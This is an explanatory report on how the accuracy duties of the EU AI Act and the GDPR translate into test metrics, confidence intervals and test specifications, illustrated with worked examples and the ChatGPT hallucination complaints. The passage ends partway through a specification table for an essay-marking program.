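# Translating Legal Requirements for Accuracy and Robustness into Measurable Properties of AI Systems

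## What the law requires and what machine learning measures

Several laws in the European Union require AI systems, or the personal data that organisations process with them, to be accurate. Some also require robustness, which in law means roughly resilience to errors and faults, and in machine learning means keeping performance when the inputs change. These laws rarely name a metric or a required score, so someone, usually an engineer or compliance officer at the company that built the system, has to turn the legal word into a test. An auditor, regulator or court may later have to judge whether it was the right test.

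The word "accuracy" makes this harder because it already has a different meaning in engineering. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch et al., 2026) discusses a skin cancer app whose makers claim that it detects melanoma with "99.8% accuracy". To an engineer, that figure is the share of all the app's answers that are correct. Melanoma is so rare that an app which always answered "no melanoma" could score about as well without ever detecting a case. The AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, requires an "appropriate level of accuracy" but specifies no metric or minimum score (European Commission, *Article 15*). In the Act, the word means something closer to how well a system does the job it is for.

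### How a legal duty reaches the engineer

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, sets general principles that bind every organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, whatever the technology. One of these principles is accuracy, which requires the data to be correct for the purpose for which the organisation uses them. Authorities do not usually approve systems beforehand. The organisation must be able to show that it complied, and if someone complains, a data protection authority or a court decides. Article 2(7) of the AI Act, in the copy kept by ETO, a research project at Georgetown University, provides that the Act does not affect the GDPR, with two narrow exceptions, so one system can fall under both laws.

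The AI Act is a product law, like the EU's rules for machinery, lifts and medical devices. Such laws set essential requirements, which fix the result a product must achieve or the risk its maker must deal with, and leave the technical solution to other documents, above all standards. The accuracy duty is an essential requirement that binds only high-risk AI systems. A system is high-risk if its use is listed in the Act's Annex III, which covers areas such as education, law enforcement and public services. It is also high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, that an outside body must check before sale under existing EU safety law. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues think a melanoma detector would probably qualify as a medical device that needs such a check.

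These high-risk duties do not apply yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, the EU amended the Act in 2026 to postpone them until 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The Act divides duties between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses the system under its own authority, as a hospital does with software it has bought. The accuracy duty falls mainly on the provider, who must also write instructions for use. The deployer must follow those instructions and monitor how the system performs. What the provider must prove depends on the system's intended purpose. According to the European Commission's *Article 3* page, this includes the context and conditions of use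 that the provider describes in the instructions, the technical file and "promotional or sales materials and statements". If a company tests its app on photographs taken by dermatologists but advertises it to anyone with a phone, it has not tested the app for the purpose it advertises. The same article defines performance as the ability to achieve the intended purpose, so a score without a stated use does not establish performance under the Act.

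Standards supply the detail that essential requirements leave out. A standard is a document in which experts agree on terms, methods or requirements, and following one is normally voluntary. For a harmonised standard, the Commission asks the European standards bodies (here CEN and CENELEC) to draft it, reviews the result and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. A system that conforms to the standard then has a presumption of conformity, but only with the legal requirements that the standard covers, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 40* page. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that this presumption shifts the burden of proof, so an authority that doubts the system has to show that it falls short. Providers may also choose not to follow the standard and prove compliance another way.

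No provider can claim that advantage for accuracy today. CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard written for the Act, EN 18286, appeared in July 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, dates its legal effect to 14 October 2026. But EN 18286 covers quality management, meaning how a company organises and documents its work, so a provider that follows all of it gains no presumption about how often its system is right. The standard on accuracy and robustness, prEN 18229-2, is still a draft, which DIN, the German standards institute, lists under the date January 2027 on its page for *AI trustworthiness framework*.

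Engineers can meanwhile draw on international standards, but these give no presumption of conformity unless the EU adopts and cites them. According to iTeh's *ISO/IEC PRF 25059* page, ISO/IEC 25059 offers consistent terms for specifying and measuring the quality of an AI system. ISO's draft ISO/IEC 24029-3 covers statistical methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks. The better-known ISO/IEC 42001 helps an organisation set up an AI management system, but the European Commission judged that its goals and definitions do not match the quality management that the Act demands, so it requested a new standard.

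The Act also requires a check before release, called conformity assessment. Under the European Commission's *Article 43* text, providers in every Annex III area except biometrics assess their own systems, without an outside body. In practice the company chooses, runs and marks the test, and a national market surveillance authority may ask to see the paperwork afterwards. A provider of a biometric system may assess itself only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or equivalent specifications from the Commission. Otherwise it needs a notified body, an independent assessor that a member state has designated. Medical devices and other regulated products follow the usual procedure for their sector, in which a notified body checks the AI requirements along with the rest. These are the rules as the EU adopted them in 2024. The 2026 amendments changed Article 43, so providers should check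 the current wording before relying on this summary.

The Commission expects harmonised standards to give providers a clear path to showing compliance. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the finished accuracy standard to cover mainly how to select, measure and document metrics, leaving the acceptable error rate to the provider and, in the end, to the enforcement agencies. They argue that EU standards bodies usually avoid hard questions of value, that the uses of AI are too varied for one figure, and that experts have reached no general agreement on tolerable error rates. Existing international standards on software testing lend this some support, since they too favour procedure over levels of performance. The two expectations are compatible, since a provider might one day gain the presumption of conformity by following the procedure while setting its own acceptable error rate.

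### Counting errors

Suppose a company sells city offices a program that reads parking permit applications and flags incomplete ones so that a clerk can write to the applicant. The company tests it on 1,000 applications, of which 100 are incomplete. These 100 are the "positive" cases, the ones the program is supposed to find. The program flags 90 of them, along with 90 complete applications.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
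|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete | 90 (true positives) | 10 (false negatives) | 100 |
| Complete | 90 (false positives) | 810 (true negatives) | 900 |
| Total | 180 | 820 | 1,000 |

Nearly every metric for a yes-or-no system is a fraction made from these four counts:

- **Sensitivity**, which machine learning engineers call recall, is the share of true cases that the program finds: 90 / 100 = 90%.
- **Specificity** is the share of non-cases that it correctly leaves alone: 810 / 900 = 90%.
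- **Classification accuracy** is the share of all answers that are correct: (90 + 810) / 1,000 = 90%.
- **Positive predictive value**, or precision, is the share of flags that are right: 90 / 180 = 50%.

The seller can truthfully advertise the program as 90% accurate, even though half of the applicants who get a letter about a missing document will have sent a complete application. A program that flagged nobody would also be 90% accurate, because 900 of the 1,000 applications are complete. The two figures differ because classification accuracy counts missed cases and false alarms equally, while positive predictive value ignores missed cases. If the program had found only 9 incomplete applications and raised 9 false alarms, its positive predictive value would still be 50%.

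Under the GDPR, a lawyer may want to know whether the entry "incomplete" is correct about one particular applicant. This can't be determined from any of the four fractions, because they are calculated from results for 1,000 people.

### What a test result is worth

The 1,000 applications are a test set, meaning cases with known right answers that the developers set aside while building the system. The separation matters because a system can do well on examples it has learned from and badly on new ones. The Act uses the term "testing data" for data used in an independent evaluation to confirm the system's expected performance before release.

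A test set is a sample, and another 1,000 applications would have given slightly different counts. A confidence interval is a range of values for the true rate that are compatible with the result. The program found 90 of 100 incomplete applications, and by a common method (Wilson's) the 95% interval for its sensitivity runs from about 83% to 94%. The interval for specificity is narrower, about 88% to 92%, because it is based on the 900 complete applications, whereas sensitivity is based on only the 100 incomplete ones.

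The interval accounts only for random variation in which pages ended up in the test. If the city redesigns its form next spring, the program will process pages unlike those in the test, and its sensitivity may fall well below 83%. Engineers call this distribution shift, meaning that the data a system processes in use differ from the data used to build or test it.

Developers often report results on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that many teams share to compare their models. Such results fit the legal question badly because, as Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues observe, evaluation in machine learning research mostly compares models to find the better one, while the Act's accuracy duty concerns whether a single system is good enough for a particular use. A model's rank on a benchmark doesn't settle this, since even the top model may not be good enough for that use and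 a lower-ranked one may be.

All of this assumes that each case has one right answer. Generative models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, produce text, images or other content, and many outputs can be acceptable for the same request. A single answer may also contain several true statements and a false one. Anyone filling in a table like the one above must therefore first decide what to count as one unit, such as a whole answer or a single statement, and who judges it.

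### The test specification

A legal duty becomes testable when someone writes a test specification that states what is measured, what counts as an error, which cases are covered, which statistic is used, what the pass mark is, and how long the result must hold. A specification for the permit program might look like this, with pass marks invented for the example.

| Entry | Permit program |
|---|---|
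| What is measured | Whether the program tells incomplete applications from complete ones, on scanned paper forms, before a clerk has seen them |
| What counts as an error | A flag on a complete application, or no flag on an incomplete one; two clerks working separately decide which is which, and a supervisor settles disagreements |
| Over which cases | 1,000 applications drawn at random from a year's post at the offices that will use the program, none of them used to build it |
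| By which statistic | Sensitivity and specificity, each with a 95% confidence interval |
| With what pass mark | The lower end of the interval is at least 80% for sensitivity and 85% for specificity |
| For how long | Until the form changes, with a fresh sample every six months |

The program passes on the counts above, since the lower ends of the intervals are 83% and 88%. If the company had required a lower end of at least 85% for sensitivity, the program would have failed with the same 90 finds in 100. It would have passed if the entry had read only "sensitivity of at least 85%", without mentioning the interval. Small differences in wording can decide the outcome, so it is better to settle the wording before anyone sees the results.

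Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues divide the evaluation of a system into four choices: selecting metrics, balancing them against each other, measuring them on representative data, and setting thresholds. These choices correspond to the specification's entries on cases, statistic and pass mark. Errors and duration need separate entries because the laws differ on them, and because a test with no statistical flaws can still count the wrong things as errors.

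If the permit program were a high-risk system, the Act would settle some of the entries more fully than others. The system's intended purpose would largely determine what the company must measure and over which cases. The company could choose the statistic, but its technical documentation would have to include the metrics, a justification of them for this system, and the expected accuracy both overall and for relevant groups of people. The Act requires consistent performance throughout the system's lifecycle but sets no interval for retesting, so the six months would be the company's own choice. The Act's only standard for the pass mark is "appropriate", so the company would have to choose its 80% and give reasons for it.

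## What the GDPR counts as inaccurate personal data

The AI Act's accuracy duty applies to how well a system performs, while the GDPR's applies to personal data. Personal data is any information about an identifiable person, whether a clerk typed it or a model generated it. If the permit program records a complete application as incomplete, the city holds a false statement about that applicant, no matter how high the program's specificity is.

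### The principle and the rights that enforce it

Article 5(1)(d) of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. The organisation responsible, which the GDPR calls the controller, must also take every reasonable step to erase or correct without delay any data that are inaccurate "having regard to the purposes for which they are processed". The article does not specify an error rate or a test method.

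Two rights let individuals enforce the GDPR's accuracy requirement. Article 16 lets a person have inaccurate data about them corrected and incomplete data completed, for instance by adding a statement. Article 17 lets them have data deleted on certain grounds, with exceptions that include freedom of expression and information. It doesn't list inaccuracy as a ground, but it does list unlawful processing, and a person can argue that keeping data known to be false is unlawful.

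The controller normally has one month to tell the person what it has done about a request, and can take two more months if the request is complex. PANELFIT's *Related articles and recitals*, guidance from an EU-funded research project, explains that the controller may have to restrict its use of the data while it checks a disputed fact. It must also pass on any correction to everyone it gave the data to, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort.

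The GDPR comes closest to a performance requirement in recital 71. Recitals explain a law's articles and do not create duties on their own. Recital 71 says that controllers who carry out profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics, such as their creditworthiness, should use appropriate mathematical or statistical procedures, correct the factors that make data inaccurate and minimise the risk of errors. The risk of error is a property of a procedure applied to many people, so a measured error rate is relevant evidence here. But neither "minimise" nor the AI Act's "appropriate" sets a threshold that a system must meet.

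### One statement, judged by its purpose

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) explained how to decide whether a piece of data is accurate in *Peter Nowak v Data Protection Commissioner* (2017). Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, failed the same open-book exam four times and then asked the accountants' institute for all the data it held on him. The institute sent 17 documents but withheld his exam script, which it did not consider personal data. The Court held that both his answers and the examiner's comments were personal data.

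The Court ruled that the right to correct inaccurate data does not let a candidate correct his wrong answers after the exam. The institute collected the answers to find out what he knew on the day, and his mistakes are evidence of that. The script would be inaccurate if the institute had mixed it up with another candidate's, or if the written comments did not match what the examiner thought. By the same reasoning, a log that a company keeps to study its chatbot's mistakes can accurately record a false statement about someone, but the same statement is inaccurate when the chatbot gives it to a user as an answer.

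*Nowak* was decided under the GDPR's predecessor, a 1995 directive, but the Court applied the same test to the GDPR in *Deldits*, which the CJEU's *GDPR and transgender identity* (2025) summarises. Hungary had granted asylum to VP, an Iranian national, based on medical certificates stating that VP was born female and had a male gender identity. The asylum authority nevertheless registered VP as female, and in 2022 it refused to change the entry because VP had not proved that they had undergone surgery. The Court left the Hungarian judges to establish why the authority collected the data, but added that if the purpose was to identify VP, the entry would appear to refer to the gender VP lived in.

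The ruling also lets an authority ask for evidence that is relevant, sufficient and reasonable to require, but never for proof of gender reassignment surgery, according to the extracts in *CJEU Case C-247/23 / Judgment* (2025) from the EU's fundamental rights agency (FRA).

National courts can still disagree about what a record is for. EU Law Analysis (2026), a legal blog, reports that Hungary's supreme court rejected a transgender woman's claim that her recorded sex was inaccurate. She had relied on *Deldits*, but the court held that the register in her case served a different purpose. The blog's author thinks the court was wrong.

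These rulings make a test's answer key harder to prepare. A tester who sees only the entry "female" and a person's medical history can't mark the entry right or wrong without knowing the register's purpose. The specification therefore needs to state the purpose of each field and the evidence that will settle disputes about that field before anyone counts errors.

### Data accuracy and statistical accuracy

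The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, and its regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has done the most to separate the legal meaning of accuracy from the engineering one. *What do we need to know about accuracy and statistical accuracy?* (ICO, 2023) uses "accuracy" for the legal principle and "statistical accuracy" for how often an AI system gives the correct answer on labelled test data. The legal principle applies to all personal data that go into a system or come out of it, but a system doesn't have to be right every time to comply.

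Statistical accuracy still matters legally, mainly under the fairness principle rather than the accuracy principle. The ICO advises that a system that makes inferences about people must be accurate enough for its purpose, and that organisations must allow for wrong inferences when making decisions. This advice does not bind authorities in the EU, and the ICO has had it under review since June 2025, when a new UK data law took effect.

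The distinction is most useful for predictions. Suppose a lender's model gives each of 500 borrowers a 20% probability of default, and 100 of them later default. The lender did not hold a false statement about the 400 who repaid, because a 20% chance of default is compatible with repaying. If the lender had recorded "will default" for all 500, 400 of those records would have been false. The ICO's *How do we ensure individual rights in our AI systems?* says that a prediction is not inaccurate if the organisation intends it as a score and not as a statement of fact, and that the right to correction then does not apply.

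The label has to be visible wherever someone uses the score. The ICO wants records to show that an entry is a "statistically informed guess" and which system produced it. If the organisation learns that the guess came from wrong data or a flawed system, it should record that too. The person concerned may ask the organisation to add evidence against the guess.

Thomas Helbing, a German data protection lawyer, reads the principle more widely than the ICO does. In his *Accuracy (Article 5(1)(d) GDPR)*, forecasts and other value judgments can be inaccurate if they rest on false facts, false premises or faulty inference. Whether a characteristic really correlates with ability to pay is then a question of data accuracy. Under both readings, a score calculated from someone else's income is inaccurate. They differ on a score that a bad model calculates from correct inputs, which the ICO treats mainly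 as a fairness problem.

A lender can prepare for either reading by checking calibration, meaning whether predicted probabilities match actual default rates. If only 5% of the people given a 20% risk of default do default, calling the score a probability is a weak defence, because the probability is wrong.

Under the ICO's *Generative AI third call for evidence*, a consultation from April 2024, how accurate a generative model must be depends on its purpose. A model that helps game designers with storylines may invent facts about real people, because nobody needs those facts to be true. A model that summarises customer complaints has to reflect the documents accurately and contain correct information about the customer. Developers whose model is not accurate enough for some uses should prevent those uses, for example through contracts with the businesses that buy access.

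Defining the purpose once for the whole product works well if the product has a single use. A general chatbot may write a short story about a person and then answer a question about who that person is, so its provider can't define one purpose for everything it does. A test therefore has to classify each request, and how users understand the answer becomes part of the evidence.

### What a high score leaves behind

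Suppose a company's system makes one factual claim, such as a current employer, about each of a million people, and 99.9% of the claims are correct. The other 1,000 people each have a right to have the false claim about them corrected. The company can't cite the system's overall accuracy as a reason to refuse any of them, even though an engineer would usually be very pleased with 99.9%.

If the company tested a random sample of 1,000 claims, it would find one false claim on average. It would learn its approximate error rate but identify only about one of the 1,000 people who have false claims made about them. To find the rest, it would have to check every claim or wait for people to complain.

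The number of people affected also grows with the number of claims about each person. If the system makes ten claims per person with the same error rate, and the errors are independent, the chance that someone has at least one false claim is 1 − 0.999¹⁰, or almost 1%, so roughly 10,000 people would be affected.

A controller must be able to show that it took reasonable steps, and the 99.9% figure, if it comes from a sound test, helps show that it took them before anyone complained. After a complaint, the duty concerns the particular statement.

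### The disputes over ChatGPT

In May 2024 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, published a report by its taskforce on ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. The law firm William Fry's *AI, ChatGPT and the EDPB* describes the report's contents as preliminary views. The taskforce found that the way OpenAI trains the model can lead it to produce made-up outputs. It also expected users to take statements about individuals as fact "regardless of their actual accuracy", in a passage that GRC World Forums quotes. The taskforce gives less weight than the ICO's consultation to a provider's declared purpose, and more to how people are likely to read the answers.

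The taskforce found that although OpenAI's warnings help users avoid misunderstandings, they "are not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle", according to ITPro's *ChatGPT answers still can’t be trusted as EU regulators cite GDPR non-compliance*. It also observed that OpenAI steers people towards erasure when correction is technically infeasible, according to GRIP's *EU taskforce reports on tackling ChatGPT privacy challenges*.

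In April 2024 noyb, a privacy group based in Vienna, brought a test case, complaining to the Austrian authority that ChatGPT gave a wrong birth date for an unnamed public figure. Its founder, Max Schrems, confirmed that he was the person, according to Fortune's *Meta archnemesis turns his attention to OpenAI hallucinations* (2024). Théodore Christakis, a French law professor, describes OpenAI's reply in an article for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. OpenAI said it could stop the wrong date only by blocking all information about Schrems, which it refused to do on the grounds that a complete block would interfere with its freedom to inform and with the public's right to know about a public figure.

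The complaint went to Ireland, where OpenAI has its main EU establishment. noyb's case log, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, shows that the complaint reached a complaint-handling unit at the Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC) in January 2025 and was still pending late that year.

A second complaint concerned a far more damaging statement. When Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, asked ChatGPT who he was, it said he had murdered two of his children and tried to murder the third. The answer mixed this false claim with details that resembled his real life. In its complaint to the Norwegian authority, noyb (2025) alleged a breach of Article 5(1)(d). It asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and fine-tune the model (train it further) to eliminate inaccurate results. The DPC had taken over this case too by June 2025, and noyb still listed it as pending in about November 2026.

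Lawyers also dispute whether the accuracy principle covers invented statements. Meyerdierks and Jansen argue in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* (October 2026) that whether a false output is personal data depends on whether it appears factual or fictional. The answer about Holmen seems easy to classify on that test, since it presented a crime as fact in reply to a factual question. A villain with a real person's name in a story the user requested would be much harder to classify.

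The Italian action against OpenAI went furthest, though it concerned matters other than accuracy. Italy's data protection authority announced a €15 million fine in December 2024. ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations* reported that the authority objected to the lack of a legal basis for training and to poor transparency. *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), an analysis by the Italian law firm ADVANT Nctm, adds a failure to report a data breach, missing age checks and a failure to run an information campaign, but does not list a breach of Article 5(1)(d).

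A court in Rome annulled the order in March 2026 because the case belonged to the Irish authority. The court did not examine the alleged infringements. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) describes the order as the only final GDPR enforcement action of its kind, so the annulment left no decision in force on how the accuracy principle applies to a chatbot.

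The outcome now depends largely on the Data Protection Commission (DPC), which has given little indication of how it will decide. Its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) reviews five years of its advice to companies on AI products. The review has chapters on transparency, legal basis, the right to object, data minimisation, children and automated decisions, but none on accuracy. This omission may have little bearing on the two complaints, since the review covers voluntary consultations, most of them before a product's launch.

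### Whether the model itself holds personal data

A controller that has to correct a statement needs to know where it is stored. In a customer database, it is in a row that someone can edit. Regulators disagree about whether a large language model contains anything comparable.

The Hamburg data protection authority argued in July 2024 that a language model does not contain personal data. As Christakis explains the argument for the IAPP, developers break the training text into tokens, which are fragments represented by numbers, and convert these into further numbers that capture how the fragments relate to one another. The authority believes that the text loses its reference to particular people in the process. When a user later asks about someone, the model predicts likely next words and does not look up a record. The authority therefore concludes that people have no right to have the model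 corrected, but that they do have rights against the organisation that runs the whole AI system, of which the model is one part, once that system outputs personal data or retrieves them from a database. Denmark's authority had taken a similar position on what models contain.

Critics answer that a model that reliably gives Donald Trump's birth date holds the date in some form. Others think storage matters less than whether the model's use affects people. The Hamburg authority relied on the CJEU's case law for its view that extracting personal data from a model does not prove that the model contains them.

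The EDPB's Opinion 28/2024, from December 2024, calls for a case-by-case assessment of whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous. A model qualifies only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract those data from it, or obtain them by querying it, using any means they are reasonably likely to use. A developer who claims that a model holds no personal data therefore needs evidence from attempts to get such data out of it.

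On Hamburg's view, a company would test the accuracy of the finished product, with its filters, web search and instructions in place. If it used one model in two products, it would test both products. On the EDPB's view, a developer may also have to test the model without those additions, and a company that only distributes a model could have accuracy duties for the personal data inside it.

Correction would also take more work. The ICO accepts that some older types of model store a few training examples by design, and that correcting one of these may require the developer to retrain the model or delete it. It treats errors in the training data as less urgent, though an organisation still can't ignore a request to correct them. Its reason is that one wrong address among many barely affects a model, while a wrong address on a delivery label sends a parcel to the wrong house.

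On either view, a tester who examined what the model had stored would not have found the false claim that Holmen had been convicted of murder. Extraction tests look for facts that a model has memorised from its training data, and this claim was made up. Only tests of outputs can find such statements.

### What filters and disclaimers achieve

Providers mostly work on outputs. Writing for the IAPP, Christakis describes filters that detect a person's name in a draft answer, check it against a list of approved removal requests and suppress the answer if there is a match. The most urgent need for someone in Holmen's position is to stop a false statement from reaching users, and such a filter can do this quickly and without retraining the model.

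Filtering does not supply the correct fact, so it is closer to erasure than to the correction provided for in Article 16. A crude filter also removes true statements, as OpenAI pointed out in the birth-date case, and may block answers about other people with the same name. A narrow filter can miss a nickname or a question in another language. Filtering also does not protect anyone who uses the same model through a product without the filter. Christakis expects that future filters may remove single false claims about a public figure and leave the rest.

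Web search can also hide an error. The heise online article *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* reported that ChatGPT had stopped repeating the story about Holmen, and that noyb attributed this to the chatbot's new ability to search the internet. If noyb is right, the underlying model may still produce the story when search is off or finds nothing.

A disclaimer has a more limited effect, because "ChatGPT can make mistakes" warns every user about every answer without identifying the false one. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI faces GDPR complaint over ChatGPT's defamatory AI hallucinations* quotes a lawyer for noyb, who argued that a company can't spread false information and then add a small notice that all of it may be untrue. The taskforce expressed a similar view in milder terms.

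The ICO's consultation still gives labels a role, along with confidence scores and research into whether users understand them, because they can keep people from using a tool for purposes it doesn't suit. But a general notice at the bottom of the screen differs from the label on the lender's 20% score, which is part of the statement and changes what the lender claims about the borrower. With only a general notice, "he murdered two of his children" is still a flat assertion about a named man.

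### Turning the duty into measurements

Before anyone complains, the most useful figure is the rate of false claims per named person. To measure it, the tester chooses a sample of people and asks the system about each of them several times, because a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time. The tester then splits the answers into individual claims and checks every one. The sample should include people about whom little has appeared online, since results for celebrities would be almost no help in estimating the rate for someone like Holmen.

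Test results should record which person each false claim is about. Suppose a chatbot makes 50 claims about each of 500 people, and 50 of the 25,000 claims are false. The overall error rate is 0.2%. If the errors fall on 50 different people, a tenth of the sample has grounds for complaint. If all 50 concern one person, only that person does, but the problem is serious. The report should therefore give the share of people with at least one false claim alongside the overall rate, and list serious claims, such as allegations of crime, separately. The GDPR sets no acceptable level for either the share or the overall rate.

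After a complaint, the test changes from a survey of many people to a close check on one statement. A specification for a wrong birth date might look like this, again with invented pass marks:

| Entry | Correction of one birth date |
|---|---|
| What is measured | Whether the chatbot, in every version open to the public, still gives the wrong date |
| What counts as an error | Any answer with a wrong date, including a new wrong date; refusals go in a separate count |
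| Over which cases | 300 questions: the original one, rephrasings and other languages, with web search on and off |
| By which statistic | The number of wrong dates, the share of answers with the right date, and the days since the request |
| With what pass mark | No wrong dates and at least 95% right dates, within one month of the request |
| For how long | A repeat after each change to the model, filter or search function, and every three months otherwise |

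Counting refusals separately shows what kind of remedy the person received. A chatbot that declines all 300 questions no longer makes the false statement, which may satisfy someone who asked for erasure. It would fail this test because the person asked for a correction and the chatbot didn't provide the correct information. The tester should also ask some unrelated questions about the same person to check whether the fix has removed true information.

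Finding no wrong dates in 300 answers doesn't prove that the error has gone. If the chatbot still gave the wrong date in 1% of answers, the chance of seeing none in 300 would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The test can therefore rule out rates above roughly 1% with 95% confidence, provided that the questions resemble those that users ask. That may be enough for a private person whom few people look up, but if users ask about a politician 10,000 times a month, a 1% rate would still mean 100 wrong answers. Asking 3,000 questions without an error would lower the limit to about 0.1%.

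Persistence needs its own entry because a correction can stop working later even if no one changes the correction itself. A provider may replace the model but leave a filter that only catches the old wording, or a search engine may drop the page that supplied the right date. The provider should keep the questions from each complaint and rerun them before every release, as software engineers do for bugs they have fixed. When an old error returns, the controller already knows the statement is false, so it has little excuse for waiting for another complaint.

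Time to correct is measured from the day the request arrives to the first day the system passes the test. A reply that promises a fix does not count as a correction. If the company finds the error itself, the measurement should start that day, since Article 5(1)(d) requires correction without delay whether or not anyone has asked. An average is a poor summary of these times because it can hide a long delay. If a company makes 99 corrections in two days each and one in a year, its average is under six days, even though it repeated a false statement about one person for a year.

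## What the AI Act counts as an appropriate level of accuracy

The GDPR makes an organisation responsible for each false statement it holds about a person. Article 15 of the AI Act instead covers the system that produces such statements, and it applies before anyone complains. The article is short, but other parts of the Act limit what a provider can reasonably call an "appropriate level of accuracy".

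A program that marks school-leaving essays out of 100 would normally count as high-risk, because Annex III lists systems that evaluate learning outcomes. Its maker would want to know how closely the program's marks must match those of trained examiners.

### The wording of Article 15

Article 15(1), as published by the European Commission, requires providers to design a high-risk system so that it achieves an appropriate level of accuracy and performs consistently throughout its lifecycle. A good average is therefore not enough. If the essay program comes within five points of the examiners' mark on 97% of essays in June but only 83% in September, after the exam board has changed the questions, the provider has to deal with the fall even though the average is 90%.

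Article 15 explains robustness and cybersecurity in some detail, but not accuracy. Paragraph 2 requires the Commission to work with bodies such as metrology authorities, which oversee units and measuring instruments, to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. Paragraph 3 requires providers to declare a system's accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use, but neither paragraph sets a numerical level of accuracy.

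Recital 74 adds that the level should suit the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. It also refers to EU laws on measuring instruments. For a shop scale, those laws set a maximum permissible error that depends on the type of scale and the load, so an inspector can pass or fail the scale using test weights. The AI Act sets no such limits for any kind of system.

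### Accuracy as doing the task

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), which asks CEN and CENELEC to write the Act's harmonised standards, gives the clearest official definition of accuracy. For those standards, accuracy means a system's capability to "perform the task for which it has been designed". The request warns against confusing this with "statistical accuracy", which it describes as narrower and only one of several possible metrics. That description fits classification accuracy, but the ICO uses "statistical accuracy" more broadly.

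The request binds the standards bodies but not the courts, so a judge could read Article 15 differently. A very different reading is unlikely, though, because the Act's definition of performance also refers to the intended purpose.

The definition changes which system counts as more accurate. Suppose one essay-marking program gives exactly the examiners' mark on 40% of essays but is more than 20 points out on 5% of them. Another gives exactly the examiners' mark on only 25% but is never more than three points out. If only an exact match counts as correct, the first program has the higher statistical accuracy, but most schools would probably think the second is better at marking essays.

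A product can also have more than one task. If the company advertises that its program picks out essays that need a second examiner, agreement on marks does not measure how well it does this. The company needs a separate measure, such as the share of those essays that the program picks out.

A provider can make the duty only somewhat easier by describing a modest task, such as "suggests a provisional mark to the examiner". The intended purpose includes what the provider's advertising promises, and Article 9 requires providers to assess the risks of reasonably foreseeable misuse. If busy schools are likely to enter the provisional mark as the final one, the provider must take that into account.

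### What limits the provider's choice of level

Under Article 8, providers must take account of the generally acknowledged state of the art when complying with Article 15. The European Commission's request describes the state of the art as a developed stage of technical capability, based on consolidated findings and "accepted as good practice in technology". It does not necessarily include research that is still experimental. A record score by a laboratory's unreleased model would therefore not raise the standard for essay marking, but a method that established vendors have used successfully for years probably would.

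A provider can compare its results with the state of the art. If established programs come within five points of examiners on 92% of essays and a new program does so on only 80%, its provider needs a good explanation, such as that the new program can read handwritten scripts and the others can't. Matching the competition is not a complete defence, since every program on the market may be too inaccurate for the purpose.

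Article 9 sets a limit that does not depend on competitors. A provider must manage risks until it judges the remaining risk acceptable, both for each hazard and overall. The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. If schools use the program for 20,000 essays a year and it wrongly fails 0.5% of them, 100 pupils are affected. If teachers reread every failed essay and catch 80 of these mistakes, 20 pupils who should have passed still fail. The company has to decide whether that is acceptable, and a high average agreement with examiners is not enough to show that it is.

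It also needs evidence that teachers will catch 80 of the 100, because a teacher who sees the program's mark first may simply agree with it. The Act does not specify how far a human check can make up for a less accurate program.

Article 9(8) is the closest the Act comes to requiring a pass mark. Providers must test their systems against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose. The provider chooses the threshold but must do so before the test. A provider that sets its threshold at 85% after its system scores 88% has broken this rule, even if 85% would have been a sensible choice.

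The technical documentation under Annex IV must contain the metrics, the reasons for choosing them, and test reports dated and signed by the responsible people. An authority can use the dates to check whether the threshold was set before the result was obtained.

Annex IV requires separate accuracy figures for relevant groups, which can reveal differences that an overall figure hides. Suppose 9,000 of 10,000 test essays are by native speakers and 1,000 are by pupils writing in a second language. If the program comes within five points on 97% of the first group's essays and 77% of the second's, its overall figure is 95%. Annex IV sets no limit on this gap, but the provider must report the group figures as well as the overall one.

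Accuracy for some groups is hard to measure because the provider would need data on ethnicity or disability, which the GDPR gives special protection. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, lets providers use such data in exceptional cases to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough, and they must delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period has ended. The regulation also lets smaller companies submit the Annex IV information on a simplified form.

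The essay company's test specification might therefore look like this, with invented figures.

| Entry | Essay program | Basis in the Act |
|---|---|---|
| What is measured | How closely the program's marks match those of trained examiners | Intended purpose (Articles 3 and 8) |
| What counts as an error | A mark more than five points from the one that two examiners agreed on; wrongful fails also go in a separate count | No definition; the provider works it out from the purpose and the risks |
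| Over which cases | Essays from every type of school that will use the program, with enough by second-language writers to give a separate result | Article 10 on test data; Annex IV on groups |
| By which statistic | Share of essays within five points, overall and for each group; share of essays wrongly failed | Provider's choice, with reasons (Annex IV) |
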